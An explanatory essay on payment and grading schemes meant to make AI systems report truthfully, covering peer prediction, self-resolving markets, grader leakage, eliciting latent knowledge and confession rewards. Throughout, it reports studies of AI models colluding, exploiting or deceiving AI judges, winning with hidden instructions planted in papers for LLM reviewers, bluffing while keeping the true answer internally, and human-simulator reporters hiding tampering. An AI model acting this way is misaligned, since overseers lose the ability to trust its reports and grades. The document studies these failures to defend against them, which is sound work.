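Peer prediction can make it profitable for sellers to report their beliefs, but the payment does not depend on whether those beliefs are right. Two sellers that make independent errors will agree 80% of the time if each is right about 89% of the time. Sellers that make the same errors could also agree 80% of the time, and earn the same 0.193 nats, while each is right in only 10% of cases.

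AI systems are especially likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. Goel gives the example of a model that says Adam and Eve ate an apple, although the Bible doesn't name the fruit. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the target will say "apple". The expert raises this to 90% if the source says "apple" and lowers it to 40% if the source says that the Bible doesn't specify. When the target says "apple", the source earns 0.405 for repeating the mistake and loses 0.405 for correcting it. A seller that knows the others are wrong therefore has a reason to give the same wrong answer.

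The shared prior rules out a better-informed seller who knows something about the others' errors that the expert doesn't. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. But the seller submits only its own answer, so the expert has to work out the likely mistake itself.

Results by subject suggest that peer prediction is least reliable where an answer key is hardest to find. Average payments rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and biology (0.82), but were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge, payments tended to fall as accuracy rose (−0.56). Qiu and colleagues suspect that priors differ less in science. Common misconceptions could also explain part of the difference, though the experiments didn't test this.

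The rule also gives sellers no reason to look for facts that others will miss. If only one seller discovers that a client lost its customer records, mentioning this won't help the expert predict what the other seller says. The seller earns nothing for the discovery, so any cost of making it will deter the seller from looking.

### Collusion between sellers

The theorems cover cases where one seller at a time departs from the truth. Qiu and colleagues tested larger groups by instructing one, two or three of four Llama sellers to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver earned less than the honest sellers, but deceivers earned more when there were two or three of them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest sellers earned more when there were one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three. Even with three deceivers, each seller would generally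 have earned more by being honest if the others had not changed their behavior.

These deceivers had separate instructions to lie and didn't coordinate, so their lies often differed. Real colluders could agree on what to say, and copies of one model may not even need to, since they tend to answer the same question the same way. If both copies follow the same irrelevant cue, their answers always match and they score up to 0.693 nats, more than three times the score for truthful answers. The score falls to zero only if the expert recognises the cue.

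Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a model of a financial market in which informed trading programs learned by reinforcement. The programs learned to collude without being told to and made higher profits than they would have under competition, although they were not "aware" of colluding. They were not language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI systems that sell answers.

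The marginal-value mechanism doesn't designate a last seller. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect, but don't prove, that this will prevent collusion, because a newcomer could always earn money by exposing it.

In the bankruptcy example, the argument works if independent sellers keep arriving, because bribing them all would make concealment unprofitable. The first seller earns 0.311 if everyone conceals the bank's agreement and 0.044 if it discloses the agreement itself, so concealment is worth 0.267 to it. Each newcomer can earn 0.092 by revealing the agreement and will want at least that much to keep quiet. Concealment can therefore still be profitable if the first seller has to bribe two newcomers, but not if it has to bribe three.

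Copies in training are not independent, and what they learn depends heavily on how the developer assigns rewards. If the developer rewards each message separately, the second copy's correction receives 0.092, so training reinforces it and the first copy learns to disclose both facts. But if the developer rewards every copy with the group's total, concealment brings 0.311 and disclosure only 0.044, so the model learns to stay silent even though no one offers a bribe.

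A buyer that can check a few answers can also fine sellers for the wrong ones it finds. Suppose truthful sellers are right 89% of the time, sellers following a cue are right half of the time, and the buyer checks one question in twenty. On the other questions, following the cue earns 0.5 nats more per question than answering truthfully. To cancel this advantage, the fine must be about 25 nats for each wrong answer found, or nearly 130 times the average truthful payment. This works only if sellers can't tell which questions the buyer will check.

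### Letting later sellers stand in for the outcome

In ordinary peer prediction, the seller whose answer sets the payment may know no more than the seller receiving it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a better-informed seller instead. Sellers arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If a seller moved the estimate from q₀ to q, and the final forecast is r, the seller receives

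B × [ r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)) ]

where B sets the stakes, as in Hanson's market. The last few sellers receive a flat fee because too few forecasts follow theirs. Nobody knows in advance when the market will close, so every seller has to allow for the possibility that later forecasts will determine its payment.

A seller has a reason to exaggerate when its forecast can influence the forecast that determines its payment. Suppose B is $10,000, the estimate starts at 50%, and there is a one-in-five chance that the logs contain strong evidence, which would raise the estimate to 90%. Finding no such evidence lowers it to 40%. A seller that finds none earns $201 on average by truthfully reporting 40%, but it could instead report 90%, and later sellers would believe it.

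If only one more seller follows, with independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, the lie earns $1,831 on average. With two such sellers, it loses $493, because the later evidence increasingly outweighs the false report and brings the final forecast closer to what a truthful report would have produced. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later forecasts, truth-telling by everyone is a strict equilibrium. Their general formula requires 68 later forecasts here, although two are enough, because it covers the worst cases.

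Hiding the earlier forecasts from the seller whose forecast sets the payment wouldn't solve the problem. Other sellers would then expect that forecast to be closer to the opening estimate than their own beliefs are, so they would move their reports toward the opening estimate. More independent evidence also reduces this incentive.

Unlike ordinary peer prediction, this market can pay for a fact that only one seller has found. Later sellers read that seller's forecast, infer that it has information they lack, and take that into account. If the fact is important, the final forecast will still reflect it, and the seller that found it will earn a profit.

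The proof assumes that sellers share a prior and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. AI systems can easily violate the second condition. Suppose three copies of a model read the same logs, which support an estimate of 80%. If each copy treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, the estimate rises from 80% to 94% and then to 98%, although no new evidence has been added. Scoring the earlier copies against the final forecast then rewards them for their confidence.

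Collusion is less attractive than under simple agreement, but still possible. If everyone repeats the opening estimate, the scored sellers earn nothing because no one has improved on it. If they all agree to report 99%, the first seller earns about $6,400 by moving the estimate there from 50%, and the others earn nothing unless it shares the money. A firm that controls several sellers would therefore profit from this. Sellers could also all reverse the meaning of their forecasts, an equilibrium that Srinivasan and colleagues consider less plausible.

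Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test the market, and they name empirical tests as the most important next step. The theory also doesn't cover sellers that must use resources to gather evidence, as an AI system usually does when it spends computing time on a question. More sellers may make this problem worse, since Della Penna shows that when a growing number of sellers are paid against one shared record, each seller's reward for the truth shrinks as its information becomes redundant. *Evidence Markets* (2026) also proposes a way for prediction markets to work without a verifiable outcome. Traders can submit evidence with their forecasts, or trade on their beliefs alone if they have nothing new to explain.

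## Keeping the seller from influencing its own grade

In the self-resolving market, a false forecast could shift the later forecasts that determine its payment. Any rule, even one that rewards truthful reports in theory, has this weakness if the grader has read the seller's report.

Suppose a grader will decide next year whether the platform was sound, and the retailer pays by the quadratic rule with a $10,000 stake. The seller believes the chance is 50%. If it says so, the grader is equally likely to decide either way, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 60% and argues well enough to make a favourable verdict 60% likely, the expected error falls to 0.24 and the seller earns $100 more. If it reports 90% and can make a favourable verdict 90% likely, it earns $1,600 more than it would by reporting 50%. The platform is the same in every case, and the seller earns more only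 because it has made the verdict easier to predict, much as a performative forecast makes the event itself easier to predict.

### How easily AI judges are swayed

Many developers now use language models as judges to compare other models and to set rewards in training. These judges tend to favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text contained commas. A judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if the answer was its own.

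On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code by unrelated models, even though it was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes about other models' code. Another possible reason is that a model overlooks the same errors when grading as it did when writing. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

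Hiding the author's name doesn't stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly weakened the effect. The judges seem to favor a certain kind of answer, so a seller built on the judge's model, or one that has learned to write like it, has an advantage.

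*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that adding persuasive language to mathematics solutions raised the marks AI judges gave them, even though it made the solutions no more correct. The effect remained when the judges compared two solutions side by side.

A report can also contain instructions addressed to the judge. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested this on 1,441 research papers and found that the instructions raised the average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found much larger effects in some of the 12 models it tested. Hidden instructions lifted 65–76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold when the reviewer was GPT-4o-mini or one of Google's Gemini models. The GPT-5 models were much more resistant.

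People wrote the manipulations in these experiments, but models can also learn them during training without anyone's help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that were trained on the verdicts of AI judges and then checked by a stronger model. When the training judge gave its marks without reasoning first, its marks rose while the stronger model's fell, so the problem was visible. When the judge reasoned first, both sets of marks rose, and a developer relying on the stronger model would have concluded that training was going well. But the trained models had learned answers that deceived the stronger model too. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

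A judge can reward a trick only if the model tries it, so the flaws that training exploits depend on the model as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main training runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest product. The trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of them. On hard questions, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one.

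The model exploited its judges only on hard questions, where a trick is often the only answer in a batch to earn any reward. Lyu and colleagues had first taught the small model the tricks, and without that teaching it did not exploit the judges within 300 training steps. The experiment is better evidence about which flaw a model will exploit first than about how often models exploit judges in practice.

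### Separating the decision from the grade

Advice is useful only if it affects the decision, so a buyer can't solve the problem by keeping the report from everyone. Della Penna proposes what he calls settlement factorization, in which the report may influence what the buyer does but not the verdict or measurement that determines the seller's payment (the label).

In Della Penna's migration example, the client cares about completion time, reliability, security, cost and whether the move can be reversed. Providers send free-form proposals with claims about their skills, a plan, forecasts and references. The simplest design gives everything to one language model, which chooses a provider, later decides whether the work succeeded, explains its decision and sets the payments. A persuasive proposal could then affect all four steps. Della Penna's design instead creates four separate objects.

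1. **The hardened report.** The system turns each proposal into a standard record of claims, sources, assumptions and predicted milestones. People can still read the sales talk, but it doesn't enter the record as evidence.
2. **The public decision record.** This states which provider and plan the client chose and what it concluded about matters such as reliability and risk. It can draw on every provider's record, including the winner's.
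3. **The evaluation label.** Each provider has its own label, based on evidence from outside its own proposal, such as hidden tests, logs of the completed work or a later audit.
4. **The written account.** This explains the decision and the payment to people. The system writes it from the decision record and its sources, so the account can't introduce a different verdict of its own.

Even with separate prompts for the decision and the grading, the provider can affect its own grade if the grader receives the proposal, a summary the provider wrote, or a marking scheme the provider can influence. If both prompts go to the same model, the decision and the grade may also share biases.

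### How much leakage the truth can survive

Complete separation may be impossible or too expensive, so Della Penna works out how much influence a payment rule can tolerate. He compares the grader in use with a reference grader that the seller can't influence. Leakage, ε, is the largest gap between the two graders' probabilities for any set of verdicts, with the client's decision held fixed. If a report would pass 50% of the time with the reference grader but passes 60% of the time with the grader in use, leakage is at least 0.1.

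Let L be the most that a change of verdict can alter the payment for a given report, and let D be the seller's outside interest. The margin for truth is the smallest amount by which a truthful report out-earns a false one under the reference grader, before counting outside interests. Truth-telling is then guaranteed to pay if

margin > D + 2Lε

The factor of 2 is there because leakage can lower the expected payment for a truthful report by up to Lε and raise the expected payment for a false one by the same amount.

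Suppose L is 1, ε is 0.1 and D is 0.05. The table shows what happens to two payment rules, with margins of 0.22 and 0.18, when the buyer triples the stakes. This triples L and each margin but leaves D unchanged.

| Stakes | Margin for truth | D + 2Lε | Does the truth survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.22 | 0.25 | No |
| Triple | 0.66 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Single | 0.18 | 0.25 | No |
| Triple | 0.54 | 0.65 | No |

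The first rule passes once the stakes are more than 2.5 times the original. The second fails at any stakes, because leakage can take away 0.2 for every 0.18 that a truthful answer earns. Raising the stakes widens the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.11. Higher stakes can outweigh a fixed bribe, but they also raise the reward for manipulating the grader. They don't outweigh even the bribe if it grows with the stakes, as it may for a provider whose contract is worth more when the client's budget is larger.

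A "no" in the table means the guarantee fails, though some sellers may still answer truthfully. Della Penna proves that the bound can't be improved in general, because lying gains the full 2Lε with some graders. It may gain less with others.

The condition is also hard to apply when the seller can report any exact probability. The quadratic rule barely penalises small misstatements, so the smallest margin is close to zero and any leakage exceeds it. The buyer can get a useful margin by accepting only a few widely spaced probabilities. If the seller knows that the chance is either 80% or 20% and may report only those figures, a lie costs it 0.36 of the stake. L is then 0.6, so a seller with no outside interest still does best by telling the truth if leakage is below 0.3.

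Della Penna's definition of leakage also includes biases the grader has regardless of what the seller writes, since a seller can pander to them. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind, but got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the answer "I don't know". The model knew the capitals but had learned that naming them would not be rewarded, even though nobody had manipulated the judge.

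### Reducing leakage

Hidden tests are the most direct remedy. The client could write tests of speed and data integrity before any proposals arrive and keep them secret from the providers. But tests cover only some qualities, and software that passes every test can still be hard to maintain.

Where no tests are available, the client can build the label for grading each provider from other providers' reports. It could base its decision on half of the reports, grade those against the other half, and then swap the two halves. A provider must not choose which reports are used to grade it. This fails if one firm enters under several names, because the firm is then grading itself.

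Combining several labels can add information, but it can also create leakage that no single label has. Suppose one label is pass or fail with equal probability, and a second label matches it if the seller is truthful and differs if the seller lies. Each label on its own is a fair coin toss whatever the seller does, so auditing them separately would not reveal that the seller completely controls a grade based on whether they match.

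Random audits work even if the everyday grader leaks. If the buyer uses the reference label for a random share p of answers, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. In the example, the rule with a margin of 0.22 passes at single stakes if the buyer audits more than 15% of answers. The rule with a margin of 0.18 requires auditing more than 35%, or just over 18% if the buyer also triples the stakes. The seller must not be able to predict or influence which answers the buyer audits.

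In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the random audits and proportionally higher stakes described earlier, and note that rarer audits make payments more erratic. They also tested how outside interests affect language models. When stating high confidence would get a model's contribution selected, the models raised their stated confidence by 0.22 on average, and 96% of those that could get selected this way did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.07, but 52% still got selected.

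In a second test, the models could see the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the Brier score, 75% crossed the selection threshold by misreporting. That share fell to 2.1% when the payment also cancelled the benefit of being selected, and to 0.8% when it also charged each model for the loss its selection caused the others. Outcomes in these tests were verifiable, so the results concern D and not ε.

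The best field evidence for separate graders and audits comes from human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59%.

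The researchers then tried a different system in 233 of 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent agencies re-check a random sample of their reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Because the new system combined several changes, the trial can't isolate the effect of the random checks.

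The last remedy is to limit how strongly any report can affect the judge. Differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data, can guarantee that no change in the report alters the probability of any verdict by more than a factor of e^δ. Leakage is then at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 0.095 for δ = 0.1. The guarantee covers even tricks nobody has thought of yet. If the judge works in several stages, it still holds, with δ equal to the sum of the stages' δs.

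Adding noise to the judge's finished verdict reduces the seller's influence, but it also weakens the seller's incentive to tell the truth. To reach δ = 0.1 by randomly reversing yes-or-no verdicts, the buyer would have to reverse 47.5% of them. If the seller earns a prize for matching the verdict, this cuts both leakage and the margin for truth by 95%, so the buyer gains nothing. The buyer needs to reduce the influence of the seller's report more than that of the other evidence. Removing sales talk before the judge reads the report may do this better than adding noise to the verdict.

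### Why a shared answer key weakens incentives

If a buyer with many sellers pays them all according to whether their joint decision turned out well, each seller has little influence on its own payment and so little reason to care what it reports. Suppose each seller is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the retailer follows the majority. If each seller receives $10,000 when the majority is right, one seller's report affects its payment only when the others are evenly split.

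The alternative is to pay each seller $10,000 for matching the majority of the *other* sellers, with a coin toss to settle ties. The table shows how much more a seller earns on average by telling the truth than by reporting the opposite.

| Sellers | Chance that one report decides the majority | Gain from truth, paid by the joint result | Gain from truth, graded against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
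| 3 | 32% | $1,920 | $3,600 |
| 5 | 15% | $922 | $4,752 |
| 11 | 2.6% | $159 | $5,765 |
| 21 | 0.2% | $12 | $5,981 |

Della Penna proves the same pattern for a case in which the answer depends on two facts, each known to a separate group of sellers. When sellers are graded against the shared key, the gain from answering truthfully shrinks exponentially as the groups grow. When each seller is graded against the others, the gain rises towards a fixed amount, because a larger majority is a more reliable standard.

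He concludes that a shared key would need exponentially rising stakes to overcome an outside interest of fixed size. This is true if the supplier pays $500 for each favourable report, which would be enough to corrupt the sellers once there are eleven of them. But if the supplier pays only when the retailer moves, the incentive from the bribe shrinks as fast as the incentive from the reward, since one report seldom changes the decision.

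Grading sellers against each other removes a seller's influence on its own label, but it still pays them to agree, so collusion and shared mistakes remain a problem.

### Measuring leakage

A developer can estimate leakage by changing or removing the seller's report, holding the decision and all other evidence fixed, and seeing how the grader's verdicts change. If there is no independent label to compare the verdicts with, the developer can compare them with the same grader's verdicts on randomly drawn substitute reports. Della Penna proves that leakage measured against this standard is at most twice the leakage measured against the best possible standard. The substitute standard may still be a poor guide to the truth, and then the margin will be small even if leakage is low.

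Tests like these can only set a lower bound on leakage, because someone may later find a more effective manipulation, and training a model against the judge amounts to a long search for one.

Della Penna's single-author preprint proposes experiments, such as gradually revealing a report to its grader and recording how the advantage of truth changes, but it reports no measurements, and no later test of the theory seems to have appeared. The peer-review experiments allow a rough estimate for one kind of judge. If instructions hidden in a paper turn 65–76% of rejections into acceptances, leakage for those papers is at least about 0.65. When L is 1, the margin would then have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible if payments range from 0 to 1. A buyer with such a judge has to fix or replace it before adjusting the stakes can help.

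## From a truthful payment rule to a truthful question-answering system

Suppose a payment rule works as its theory predicts: nobody colludes, the seller can't influence its grade, and the seller does best by giving the answer the rule calls for. That answer can still differ from the truth, because each rule pays for something slightly different.

### What each rule pays for

In the earlier supplier example, the seller knows about both the missed loan payment and the bank's agreement to the delay, so it puts the chance of bankruptcy at 20%. A retailer that hears only about the missed payment puts it at 40%.

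| Payment rule | What earns the most | Where the retailer's estimate ends up | How this departs from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | The seller's own belief about an event that someone will check | 20% | The belief may be wrong, and the rule doesn't cover events nobody checks |
| Ex-post value | The message that seems most useful to the buyer after reading it | 40% | The seller leaves out context that weakens its message |
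| Market making, marginal-value mechanism | The view that the buyer holds after every rebuttal | 20% if the managers believe the bank's letter, 40% if they don't | Convincing errors survive, and some truths cost too much to defend |
| Peer prediction | The answer that best predicts the other sellers' answers | 40% if the others have overlooked the letter | Sellers repeat shared mistakes |

Only the scoring rule ties the payment to the event itself. The other payments depend on what the buyer or the other sellers think, so a developer who trains a question-answering system with those payments needs a reason to expect those opinions to match the truth.

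### The case for selling information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose an ambitious standard for such a system. Let K be everything the seller knows. Ideally, the seller would choose the message i with the highest

E[ value of i to the buyer | K ]

Ideally, the seller uses its knowledge to choose a message that is valuable according to the buyer's preferences. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this standard the buyer's extrapolated volition, meaning what she would do if she were as smart as the AI. A seller that met it would share her values while keeping its superior information.

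By this standard, the missed payment alone is worth −0.047 and the two facts together are worth 0.044, so the seller would disclose both. The retailer's gain in this example is a logarithmic score, so the ideal message brings the retailer's estimate to 20%, the seller's own belief. The seller has the same target as under a scoring rule, but nobody has to wait to see whether the supplier fails.

The standard also rewards relevance. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that the seller shouldn't hand over all of K, which is far too large to be worth its cost. If reading each fact reduces the answer's value to the managers by 0.01, the two facts are worth 0.024 together, each irrelevant fact subtracts another 0.01, and an empty answer earns zero.

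People who don't know K can't apply this standard directly, but the marginal-value mechanism may bring them close to it. If the buyer overvalues a message because she is missing some fact, another copy of the model can earn a reward by supplying that fact. In the best case, this continues until no affordable fact would change her mind, and she then values each message much as she would if she knew K. She only has to recognise an improvement when a copy explains it to her, not find the answer herself. If people can reliably recognise such improvements, selling information comes close to solving outer alignment for question-answering.

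### Where the buyer's judgement falls short

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that their mechanism falls short of the ideal when a true answer costs too much to defend. It can also fall short when defending the true answer costs nothing, because it pays according to the buyer's final beliefs rather than K. Suppose the managers distrust banks and keep their estimate at 40% after reading the letter. The second copy earns nothing for producing the letter, and the first keeps its 0.311. No copy can earn more by reporting 20%, even though every copy can identify it as the better estimate.

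The theory excludes this case by assuming that the buyer and the seller start from the same probabilities, and that the buyer understands how the model's statements relate to the facts. When such a buyer considers claims 80% likely, 80% of them turn out to be true, so unsound arguments can't mislead her on average. Real people are easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues found that changes in debaters' style swayed judges. The mechanism rewards such effects unless rebuttals cancel them.

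Advice can change what people want as well as what they believe. The formula holds the buyer's preferences fixed, but a persuasive adviser might lead the managers to care more about growth and less about their customers' records. The managers would then use these new preferences to judge the advice.

Even an ideal seller considers only its buyer's interests. A true list of passwords to a competitor's systems would be valuable to an unscrupulous retailer, so the standard ranks that answer highly. A developer who wants the system to refuse has to add a penalty for harm to other people to the reward. Scoring rules need the same penalty. They also don't reward relevance, since an accurate forecast gets the same score whether the question is trivial or important.

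### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get truthful answers from a system that has information its trainers can't see. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some action sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

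The system's internal calculations must in some sense account for the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict the video so well. The developer could therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which draws on those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Truthful answers to such narrow questions could help people control systems that do much more than answer questions, because they could reject any plan that involves tampering even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

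Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answers and earn the same reward wherever people know the right answer, but the simulator earns more where people make mistakes. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990. When the system later finds a trick that people can't see, the simulator says that the diamond is safe.

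It is unclear which reporter would be favoured by training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, discuss earlier experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong models copied some of the weaker model's errors but avoided others, so they weren't simply imitating it. Harris and colleagues think models are most likely to copy errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user.

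Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and rejected each candidate once they could describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. Their objections show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

One candidate has a person operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that fool other people, and label the results herself. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer then loses reward. But a reporter could instead imitate a very thorough observer, who checks for every software flaw that a person might think of exploiting. That reporter would score as well as the translator in training but still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

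AI assistants trained by debate or a similar method might teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if these methods worked perfectly, the developer's budget could run out before people understood everything the system had learned. Training a network to make good predictions may be a much cheaper way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than explaining them to people. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may cost far more to train than one that only predicts the fold.

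A developer could also penalise complicated reporters. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the translator may be simpler if the system has already located the diamond, because the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the system represents the room only as individual atoms, finding the diamond among them may be harder than predicting what a person would say. The penalty would then favour the simulator.

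### Which payments favour the direct translator?

Approval and ex-post value don't distinguish between the two reporters, because both depend on what the buyer believes after reading the answer, and the simulator predicts those beliefs.

A scoring rule can distinguish the simulator from the translator if someone checks what happened without relying on the camera. Suppose that in 2% of training cases the diamond is gone although the camera shows it, and that somebody opens the vault after every case. A simulator that reports a 99% chance that the diamond is safe has a squared error of 0.98 in each of those cases, while a translator that knows the answer has none. With a $10,000 stake, the translator earns about $197 more per question on average. Without the cases that would have fooled people, its advantage would almost disappear. The inspection also has to detect the trick, because if the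 inspector accepts a fake diamond as real, the reporter that predicts what the inspector will say earns the most.

Debate, market making and the marginal-value mechanism favour the translator when some copy can earn a reward by pointing out the tampering with evidence that people can follow. They replace the person's first impression with her view after hearing the evidence, which is harder to predict for a simulator that has only the camera footage. But a reporter that simulates the well-informed person does as well as the translator, and it will still give the wrong answer where explaining the system's information to people is impractical.

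Peer prediction looks more promising at first. Suppose two copies of a reporter each say whether a diamond is "safe" or "gone", and an expert predicts their answers. The expert has seen the same video as the people and knows how the copies tend to answer. The diamond is gone in 10% of cases, but the video always shows the diamond and people always believe it is safe. The table gives each copy's average payment for helping the expert predict the other copy's answer.

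| What both copies do | Average payment (nats) |
|---|---|
| Report what happened | 0.325 |
| Say what a person would believe | 0 |
| Use the same hidden number to say "gone" in a random 10% of cases | 0.325 |
| Use the same hidden number to say "gone" in a random half of cases | 0.693 |

Human simulators earn nothing, because the expert can already predict their answers. Truthful copies earn 0.325, because their answers contain information that the expert lacks. But copies that read the same internal state could agree just as reliably by basing their answers on some irrelevant number in it. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, describes a similar trick in its *ELK prize results*. If the developer rewards reporters for varied answers, a reporter can use the system's internal state as a random seed and pick any story that fits the video. Peer prediction therefore favours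 the translator only if the truth is the only hidden information the copies have in common, and nothing guarantees this for copies of one model.

### From an equilibrium to a trained model

An equilibrium proof shows that no strategy available to a seller earns more than the truthful one. But training samples only some answers to some questions and makes those with higher rewards more frequent, so the result depends on which answers the model happened to produce and which questions the developer asked.

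Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how much the path matters. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it always earns b, because the reward doesn't check that answer. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and earns r only if a checker confirms the failure. When the model can find such an input in a share p of attempts on buggy programs, exposing the bug pays better than bluffing if

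p × r > b

One code model started with p = 0.735, so with r set to 1, it had an incentive to expose bugs as long as b was below 0.735.

This calculation predicted much of what happened. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, mostly logic puzzles with the same structure as the programming task. When honesty earned more reward than bluffing at the start, no run ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. But some runs went through a long stretch of bluffing first. On the programming task, honesty fell almost to zero before it recovered, so a developer who stopped training early would have been left with a model that bluffed.

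When bluffing initially earned slightly more than honesty, the outcome depended on whether the model could earn more by getting better at proving its answers. In one comparison, honesty initially earned 95% as much as bluffing. Four runs used the checker, which rewarded the model more as its proofs improved. Four others used a lottery, which rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the checker would have at the start, regardless of any improvement. Honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four checker runs and collapsed in all four lottery runs.

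Earlier payments also affected honesty. On harder puzzles, where the payment for honesty was 92% of the payment for bluffing, models trained at that rate from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and none was above 47% after 160 steps. Models that first trained with higher payments for honesty before moving to the 92% rate stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

Paying too much for exposing a bug also caused errors. When exposing a bug paid three times as much as answering "correct", the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A model that is sure a program is correct has nothing to gain by calling it buggy, since no input will make a correct program fail. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the errors mainly to spillover, in which training that makes a model more likely to answer "buggy" on one program also makes it more likely to do so on others.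 Uncertainty may also contribute, because at these payments a model earns more on average by answering "buggy" whenever it thinks the chance of a bug is above one third.

In one set of puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple readout to the model's internal state before this training. The readout could still distinguish true from false after the model had learned to bluff. The model had kept the information but stopped reporting it, which is what Christiano and colleagues worry about.

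A high score also doesn't show that a model is pursuing payment. It may have learned to tell the truth, or to say whatever graders accept, and either habit can earn the same reward in training. It can help the developer if the model isn't pursuing payment, because the payments usually stop after training. A model that was truthful only for the payment would then have no reason to continue, while one with a habit of truthfulness may keep it.

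But a model can also learn a habit the developer didn't intend. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model trained to deny superstitions about broken mirrors and cracks in the pavement. The model might learn to answer that nothing will happen and that anyone who disagrees is superstitious. It would get full marks on those questions, then give the same answer about putting a fork in an electrical socket. More varied questions would rule out this habit, but many other unintended habits would remain possible.

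Harris and colleagues tried to guide what a model learns from flawed graders. They had a model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the grader was. The prompt stated how suggestible the grader was. After training, the researchers told the model that its grader wasn't suggestible at all, a description it had never seen.

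Models trained with these descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In this experiment, a model learned from poor graders how to behave for a better one. But the nine runs differed only in random seed, and in three of them the model stayed as sycophantic as before. The correct sums were also easy for people to check, so it doesn't test whether a model would report things its graders can't see.

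### Rewarding confessions

If one reward covers style, helpfulness, correctness and honesty, a dishonest answer can win by scoring well on the other three. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, the confession, in which it lists what the answer should have achieved, reports whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

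At least within training, the design removes the model's outside interest in what it confesses, because a model that cheated on a test keeps the reward it earned by cheating and can earn a further reward by admitting it. The protection is less complete once developers try to train away the behaviour that confessions reveal, because a model that had come to value that behaviour would have a reason to hide it.

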